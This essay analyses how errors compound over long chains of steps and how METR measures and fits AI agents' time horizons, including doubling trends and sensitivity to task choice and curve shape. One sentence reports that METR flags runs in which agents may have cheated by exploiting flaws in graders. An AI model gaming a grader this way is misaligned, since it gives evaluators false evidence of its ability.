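Before training, the model solved chains of two problems about half as often as the formula predicts, and chains of five less than a tenth as often. One kind of training used only single problems, and the other began with single problems and moved on to longer chains. Both raised the single-problem score by three or four points, so that score would not have distinguished the trained models. Training on single problems hardly changed the results on chains, while training that moved on to longer chains raised completion on chains of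 two by 23 points. This gain came from a skill that single problems don't test, rather than from a small gain in step accuracy that the scoring magnified.

Motwani and colleagues describe this skill as a second factor that multiplies the accuracy of each step and depends on how far along the chain the step is. They scored only the final answers, so they inferred this factor from the gap between predicted and actual results. Some of that gap may arise because linking the problems produces unusual numbers (in one example, the money a girl still needs for a wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter), which may make later problems harder than the originals. If the model still solved the first problem 83% of the time, it solved the second only 42% of the time when it got the first right. Unusual numbers seem unlikely to explain such a large drop, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

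### The shape of the decline

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the strongest support for the constant-p formula. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task, with chains of up to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model follows instructions to update account balances, track a variable or edit a string. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and must call a tool to find each one. Mittal fitted three curves to each of the 36 pairs of model and task. Geometric decay (pⁿ) fitted best for 28 pairs. In the other eight, accuracy mostly held up and then dropped sharply.

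The tool-using task fits the formula less well than this count suggests. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of chains of eight, so the formula predicts about 76% for chains of 16, but it completed only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where the formula predicts 45%. The published rates are consistent with only 15 runs per cell, but that is enough to rule out chance for gaps this wide. One smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better on chains of 16 than on chains of four, which suggests that the two sets of chains differed in more than length.

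Mittal also reports that step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the error rate rises as a run goes on. This doesn't follow if the step scores include inherited errors. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered, so even with a constant error rate, more runs would already have gone wrong by the later steps. The study's projections to real benchmarks don't match the formula either. With the average step accuracy of 0.61 that they start from, the formula gives 2% completion at eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%.

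*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the curve's shape more strictly. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated one operation N times without tools, and an answer counted as right only if all of it was right. The operations were shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which come from quantum mechanics and follow simple rules. On all 19 curves, accuracy fell more sharply with length than it would at a constant error rate. The length at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344.

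Accuracy fell more sharply with length than the constant-p formula predicts. Under the formula, the gap between the lengths at which accuracy is 80% and 20% is twice the length at which it is 50%. Hou and colleagues measured gaps of 0.6 to 1.55 times the 50% length. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the sharper decline, because mixing easy and hard problems makes the decline more gradual.

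Splitting the work also tested whether errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. If they were, two half-length chains would together be as likely to fail as one full-length chain. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the Pauli multiplication in two parts and then joined them, its 50% length rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when it rejoined the parts, which cancelled much of the benefit when the full answer had to be right.

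The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Mittal tested at most five lengths per task and compared geometric decay only with a threshold and a straight line, so a moderately sharper curve could still have counted as geometric. Hou and colleagues had thousands of answers for each curve, but several sharp curves fitted about equally well, so they couldn't determine the exact form. They also leave the cause open.

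Newer models still score lower on longer chains, and the harness affects how quickly their scores fall. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each event must cause the next. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps, but it declined more gradually in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's score in OpenAI's Codex CLI declined least.

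### What changes late in a run

A curve of completed chains can't show which steps go wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three parts of each step separately over 400 steps. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received one record at a time and had to write how many records it had seen, copy the record's code and add the record's two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval measured the hazard rate for each part, which is the chance of an error at a given step in runs with no earlier error in that part.

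The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Copying and adding failed on about 0.4% of steps, with no clear trend. The hazard rate for duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Repeating the experiment on another machine gave nearly the same result. Self-conditioning doesn't seem to fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. However, that comparison includes only five late errors per machine.

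The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 records back about as often late in the run as early on. But the late steps also included repeats from 150 and 300 records back, and the model missed many of those. It also reported 39 false duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first. Step 300 was harder than step 30, even though the instructions were the same, because there were more stored codes to confuse.

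Serval's results on recovery are clearer. When Serval replaced the count in the model's last answer with a number ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In a harder version, where irrelevant text before each message had caused the error, the count stayed right for at least five steps in 8 of the 15 runs Serval could assess, and four of those 8 later went wrong again. An agent can therefore recover if it is repeatedly given the true state, as it was in this experiment, but a real task may not provide it.

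An agent may also lose track of the task's state before it makes a visible mistake. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, had agents keep a written record of a simulated world and compared it with the truth after every step. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the difficulty where success collapsed, the record had become badly wrong before the first invalid action, typically two steps before. Counting invalid actions would therefore have credited the agent with steps it took after losing track.

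Song and Cai also found a sharp drop in success. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all 100 runs with 5 things to track, the smallest number tested, and in none of the 100 runs at each setting of 20 or more. If each thing to track had added the same small, independent risk of failure, success with 20 would still have been about 90%, even allowing for a true success rate slightly below 100% with 5. However, Song and Cai chose this puzzle for their main tests partly because success had dropped steeply in a pilot, and they varied how much the agent had to track rather than how many steps it took.

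### Which failures make a jump sharper

On many real tasks, completion rates are higher than pⁿ because errors cluster and agents recover from mistakes. In these artificial chains, the main departure from pⁿ is that steps become more likely to fail as the chain grows, so completion rates are lower than early steps predict. This makes completion drop more sharply with length, but it doesn't necessarily make progress over time look sharper on a task of fixed length.

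If later steps are always riskier than early ones in the same proportion, and every risk halves each year, then the total risk also halves each year. Completion rises from 10% to 90% in about four and a half years, as it does when all steps are equally risky, but the rise starts later. Suppose instead that the task length a model can complete half the time doubles each year, and that total risk grows with the square of the length, which gives about as sharp a drop as Hou and colleagues measured. The rise then takes a little over two years. Their data compare models released at about the same time, so they can't show which kind of progress is more realistic.

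Steps can also differ in difficulty from the start. *LEAD* (2026) finds that one step a model consistently gets wrong can block a whole chain, even if the model is good at all the others and takes a majority vote over several attempts. If 19 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, average step accuracy is 95% but completion is only 5%. If the model then learns the hard step and succeeds at it 95% of the time, this real improvement in one skill raises completion to 93% but average step accuracy only to 99.7%.

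When errors cluster in particular runs, jumps in completion become less sharp, because completion depends mostly on the share of runs that go well. Serval saw signs of this in the larger Qwen3-32B. Of 20 runs, five failed within 25 steps and six never failed in 400. With a constant error rate and a typical first failure near step 100, only about four runs in total would fall into those two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant after Serval's strictest correction. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, and describes long runs as tending to go either well or badly wrong.

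The assumption that agents never recover from errors came closest to holding, at least for models without thinking or outside help. If agents learn to repair errors, completion rates rise faster over time. If the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired both halve each year, the rate of lasting errors falls fourfold a year, and the completion rate climbs from 10% to 90% in about half the time it would take if only the error rate halved.

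These experiments barely test the remaining assumption, that a task needs every step, because the researchers built their chains to make it true. A long success is also no evidence against compounding, because the formula allows for one when step accuracy is high enough. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) computes MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones, and presents the result as a challenge to pessimism about long chains. Under the formula, a model with a step accuracy of 99.65% would get all 196 calls right about half the time.

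## METR's time horizon: turning pass/fail runs into a length of task

When a task is a chain of identical steps, researchers can report how many steps a model completes half the time. Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to finish it. METR then fits a curve to an agent's passes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

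Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmarks were saturating quickly and none could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its announcement of the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explained that it chose length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

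### Tasks and human times

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA, so that it could also measure models from before 2023. Each SWAA task is a single step that takes a person one to 30 seconds.

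The shortest tasks are trivial for a programmer. In one, rated at three seconds, the agent has to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 while keeping all its functions.

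To time the tasks, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. The paper uses more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR leaves people's failed attempts out of this average. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Those who failed might have needed much longer to finish, in which case the recorded times are too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

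Some tasks have no usable human completion time, so METR relies on estimates for them. The first suite had 21 such tasks. Estimates are more common among long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In the enlarged suite of January 2026, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

The times also depend on who does the work. On real jobs that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times because the people it pays start with no background on the project.

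### From runs to passes and failures

Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the original study, and METR now makes six runs per task. Every run is scored 1 or 0. Many tasks, including all of SWAA, have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold meant to represent human performance, and a run passes if it reaches it.

On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. A human attempt must also reach this score to count as a success. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

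With any threshold, a small improvement near the cutoff can turn a fail into a pass. Kwa and colleagues checked whether this affected one of their main findings, that OpenAI's o3 did better than the long-run trend predicted. It still did when they used continuous scores, so the thresholds alone don't explain its lead. The check only changes the scoring of tasks that have a continuous score.

Software and staff flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

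Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of nine times. The 228 tasks in the enlarged suite belong to 79 families (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

### The fitted curve

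For each agent, Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve that relates the chance of success p to the task's human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When the task length t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable, given the weights.

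The curve is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (67%), 1 to 2 on a four-hour task (33%) and 1 to 8 on a 16-hour task (11%).

Solving the same equation for t gives the task length at which the agent succeeds at any other rate p:

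t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For the 80% horizon, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25. If h is 120 minutes, the 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25, or 30 minutes, when β = 1, and 120 × 0.25^(1/0.7), or about 17 minutes, when β = 0.7. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

| Success rate | Task length at β = 1 | Task length at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
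| 80% | 30 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | 10 seconds |

These values of β assume natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with logarithms to base 2, so a slope of 1 in their version corresponds to 1.44 here.

Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. If tasks were chains of equal, independent steps, the ratio would be about three. The two horizons also doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days for the 80% horizon and every 207 days for the 50% horizon. Under the formula, they double at the same pace if β stays the same from model to model, because every horizon is then a fixed multiple of h.

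The bottom row of the table is the least reliable, because few tasks are that short and a handful of faulty ones could change the result. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be broken or unfair, because if 2% were, even a perfect agent would score 98% and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

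### Intervals and the trend line

An agent's horizon depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. To estimate how much, Kwa and colleagues use a bootstrap, building 10,000 new data sets by drawing at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They draw task families first, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The spread of the resulting horizons gives a 95% confidence interval. The intervals are wide. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

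These errors are largely shared between models. If the suite's two-hour tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons changes less. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the trend than about any single horizon.

The bootstrap treats human times as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which is untested, because the long tasks would then be longer than their recorded times suggest.

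To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were at the frontier when they came out. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. According to the fit, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval from 166 to 240 days.

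### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour time horizon describes performance on METR's suite, which covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

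METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Employees draw on months of background that METR's participants lacked, and most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

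Finally, METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### Why the horizon can rise smoothly

METR calculates the time horizon entirely from pass/fail runs, but the horizon doesn't have to jump the way the score on a single long task can, because it combines results from many tasks that agents start to pass at different times.

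Suppose a suite has five tasks, of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps. An agent has to get every step right, and its error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Success on the 20-step task | Success on the 160-step task | Average over all five tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% | 0% | 22% | 14 steps |
| 1 | 2.5% | 60% | 2% | 38% | 27 steps |
| 2 | 1.25% | 78% | 13% | 55% | 55 steps |
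| 3 | 0.63% | 88% | 37% | 71% | 111 steps |
| 4 | 0.31% | 94% | 61% | 84% | 221 steps |

The score on the 160-step task alone barely rises for a year and then climbs steeply. The average over the five tasks rises by 16 or 17 points a year for three years, because whenever one task is nearly solved, the score on a longer one is starting to rise. If all five tasks had 160 steps, the average would climb as steeply as the score on the single task.

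Real tasks of the same human length also differ in difficulty, which spreads the climb out further. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which it then estimated to have a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Its roughly even record at that length came mostly from combining tasks it could do with tasks it couldn't, rather than from having even odds on each task. When a later agent starts passing some of the tasks GPT-5 always failed, the result on each of those tasks may change abruptly while the overall pass rate changes only slightly.

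This smoothing needs enough tasks at each length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0% on tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. If the six tasks have equal weight, changing the result of one changes the score for that range by 17 percentage points.

A smooth trend is also weak evidence of how gradually any one ability improved. Kwa and colleagues looked for the causes of the growth by reading failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, the agent had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the difference suggests that agents had become much better at recovering from mistakes, which would raise success on many tasks at once.

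### Points or hours

Measuring the time horizon in hours can make steady progress look explosive, which is a different distortion from the sudden jumps that pass/fail scoring can make it appear to have.

In the five-task example, the agent's average score rises almost linearly for three years while its horizon doubles every year. The two columns differ because each task is twice as long as the one before, so each time the score rises by the same amount, the horizon doubles again.

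METR's suite has roughly the same property. Its tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, and an agent would double its horizon with each gain of about six percentage points. If a developer's models gained six points every seven months, that progress would appear as a straight line on a chart of scores and as an exponential curve on METR's chart of time horizons. The real tasks aren't spread so evenly, but the relation between score and task length is close to the one this argument needs. Averaged over all models, success fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 80% of the variation.

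METR's staff have been fairly careful about what the growth means. In their announcement, they describe capabilities as increasing very rapidly "in some sense" and call the connection to real-world impact unclear. They do defend the exponential shape, which fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. This comparison shows how the number of hours grew, but doesn't test whether hours are the right unit for capability.

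There may be no right unit for AI capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit is always the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Claims of exponential progress, or of a big leap, need such a scale. A small increase in a benchmark score may be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Scores can still usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

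Nguyen and Fithian found evidence that hours are uneven in this way. They used the agents' results to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared this difficulty with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose nearly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

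Kwa and colleagues mention the extreme case of a future AI with an infinite time horizon, which would succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length. Its score on a suite of tasks would still have changed by only a finite amount.

The horizon in hours is still meaningful. A company that wants to hand over jobs that take its staff a day has good reason to care when the horizon on similar work passes eight hours, however much the models' underlying skill has changed. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the length of the jobs the company can hand over grows exponentially. To conclude that the models' ability has also grown exponentially, we would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on how long people take to do the tasks.

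### From seven months to under four

METR replaced the original suite in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023.

The time horizon doubled faster among recent models, and the estimated doubling times were shorter under the new suite than under the old one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days under the new suite, compared with 165 under the old. For those released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the choice of tasks.

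By then the best agents were passing most of the tasks METR had. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally and described the benchmark as nearly saturated. When an agent passes nearly every task, too few failures remain to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

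METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

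That is about 110 days, or half the doubling time in the original paper. It falls between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days and 89 days, so it isn't clear evidence of a new acceleration. It is also consistent with the growth in the horizons themselves. Going from Opus 4.5's roughly five hours to a 40-hour week would take three doublings, or about 11 months at this rate.

Some of the work in the update has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The work-week figure shouldn't be read as covering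 jobs like these.

Kwa and colleagues also used their trend to forecast when the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, but they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would move the date to 2027 or even late 2026. A month is about two doublings from a 40-hour week, and at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month around the middle of 2027.

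## How far a leap in time horizon depends on the tasks and the fitted curve

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about two and a half times as long. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days, the pace METR measured for models released since 2023, it would have grown by only about half in that time.

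Some of the difference comes from a change of tasks. The first figure is from METR's original suite, and the second is from the enlarged suite of January 2026. When METR (2026) re-estimated older models' horizons on the new suite, Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Other models' horizons changed more, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions falling by 35% and 57%. On the new suite, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.2 times as long as Opus 4.5's.

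Even that figure is very uncertain, because each model's 95% confidence interval just includes the other's estimate. Much of the error affects both estimates in the same way, so Opus 4.6 is very probably the better model, but the size of its lead depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

### Four research problems

Alexander Barry examined how the tasks and the fitted curve affect time horizons in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR. The instructions and solutions for about 15% of the suite's tasks are public. Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon changes as little as most models' do, the leap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrinks to between 1.2-fold and 1.5-fold, which is no faster than the trend since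 2023.

Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, the eight-hour research problems. The new suite includes five of them, and Opus 4.5 had room to improve on four.

| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Working out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
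| Repairing a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR uses a threshold to turn continuous scores on these problems into passes and failures. Barry's note gives only the pass rates, which can rise steeply when scores improve modestly. Suppose an agent's scores on the scaling-law problem follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 10% of the pass mark. If its average score rose by about 18% of the pass mark, its pass rate could go from 25% to 86%.

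Opus 4.5 passed some of its runs on three of the four problems, so some of its scores on those problems were already above the passing threshold. On the fourth problem, where the pass rate went from 0% to 100%, its scores may have been just below the threshold or far below it. Rescoring the runs with continuous scores, as Kwa and colleagues did for o3, would show how close they were.

Because the tasks are public, Opus 4.6 might also have seen the solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 did well on similar optimization problems in Anthropic's own tests. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it may be specific to optimization. The suite has so few long tasks that improvement on one kind of work can look like improvement on long tasks in general.

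### Why passing more short tasks can shorten the horizon

Barry also altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

This happens because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope β, so one slope has to fit both short and long tasks. A steep curve predicts that an agent will almost never fail a very short task. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed such tasks, and logistic regression heavily penalizes a curve that makes those failures nearly impossible. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts against the curve about as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. The best fit is therefore a shallow curve, which also falls slowly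 at long task lengths and so reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Two points determine a logistic curve, so Barry's figures are enough to roughly reconstruct both fits. The table is based on an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for the real results and 130 minutes for the altered ones.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, all short tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
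| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 36% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

Both fits use the same results for long tasks. The second curve is lower there only because failures on short tasks no longer affect the fit. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. If it had many 100-hour tasks and Opus 4.6 failed them, those failures would lower the right-hand end of the curve. Of the models Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter 50% horizon after this change, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks.

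With the two-parameter curve, an agent's 80% horizon can also fall when the agent improves on tasks it usually fails. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, explains this in a January 2026 note for METR.

A mistake in METR's software had also been making the curves too shallow. Until 3 March 2026, the software chose the slope and horizon that maximized C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C set to 10. The β² term is a form of regularization that penalizes steep slopes. Removing its influence shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

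The mistake made weak models' horizons too short. Most of the suite's tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so the results on those tasks largely determine the right-hand side of the curve. Making the curve shallower then lowers its left-hand side, so it crosses 50% at a shorter length. Because the mistake also made strong models' horizons too long, it exaggerated the growth in horizon from weak models to strong ones.

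### Eight hours or twelve

Barry tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One gives every model the same slope. Another caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task counts for less. Others use curves with thicker tails, or average the pass rates on tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthen the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

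To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The common-slope curve had the lowest error on both measures, though METR's usual curve and several others did nearly as well. With the common slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes.

The human completion times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is overestimated. This lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

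Counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours shortens recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry's other correction adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Under METR's usual curve, this shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% on the full suite and 26% on the private tasks. Barry warns against relying on these numbers. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

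| How Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was calculated | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Common slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 5 h 45 min |
| METR's usual curve, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Common slope, adjusted for noise | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

Every figure in the table is inside the published confidence interval, though the lowest is barely inside it. Once the noise is removed, the choice of tasks still changes the horizon by more than two hours, but the choice of curve hardly changes it. Barry also considers the tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

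Other corrections would lengthen the horizons, as ErnestScribbler's adjustment for people's failed attempts did. Those attempts were left out because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. So we can't assume that 12 hours is too high just because most of Barry's alternatives are lower.

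### Too few long tasks

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* criticized the shortage of long tasks in METR's original suite. The best models' time horizons had grown from about one hour to about four that year, and the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Those tasks' topics were also public, so a developer could train its models on similar tasks, perhaps without intending to affect METR's results.

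In the January note, Kwa accepted that the small number of tasks was becoming a problem. The confidence intervals already reflected this, and Kwa had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But Kwa defended the long-run trend because it is based on horizons ranging from seconds to hours, so an error in one part of that range changes the overall slope very little.

This is a good defence of the six-year trend, but it works less well for the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, which depends much more on the long tasks. The note acknowledges part of this problem, since most of those tasks have only estimated human times, and METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

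Enlarging the suite helped only briefly. The tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. The new suite had 19 software tasks longer than that, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. It never solved the other five, which left little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, which delayed the same problem for later models.

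### Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty

METR's curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 models by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve that never falls. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together.

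Both versions follow the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian tested both curves on task families left out of the fit, and both curves predicted the results better than the common-slope curve on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch can't explain the leap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

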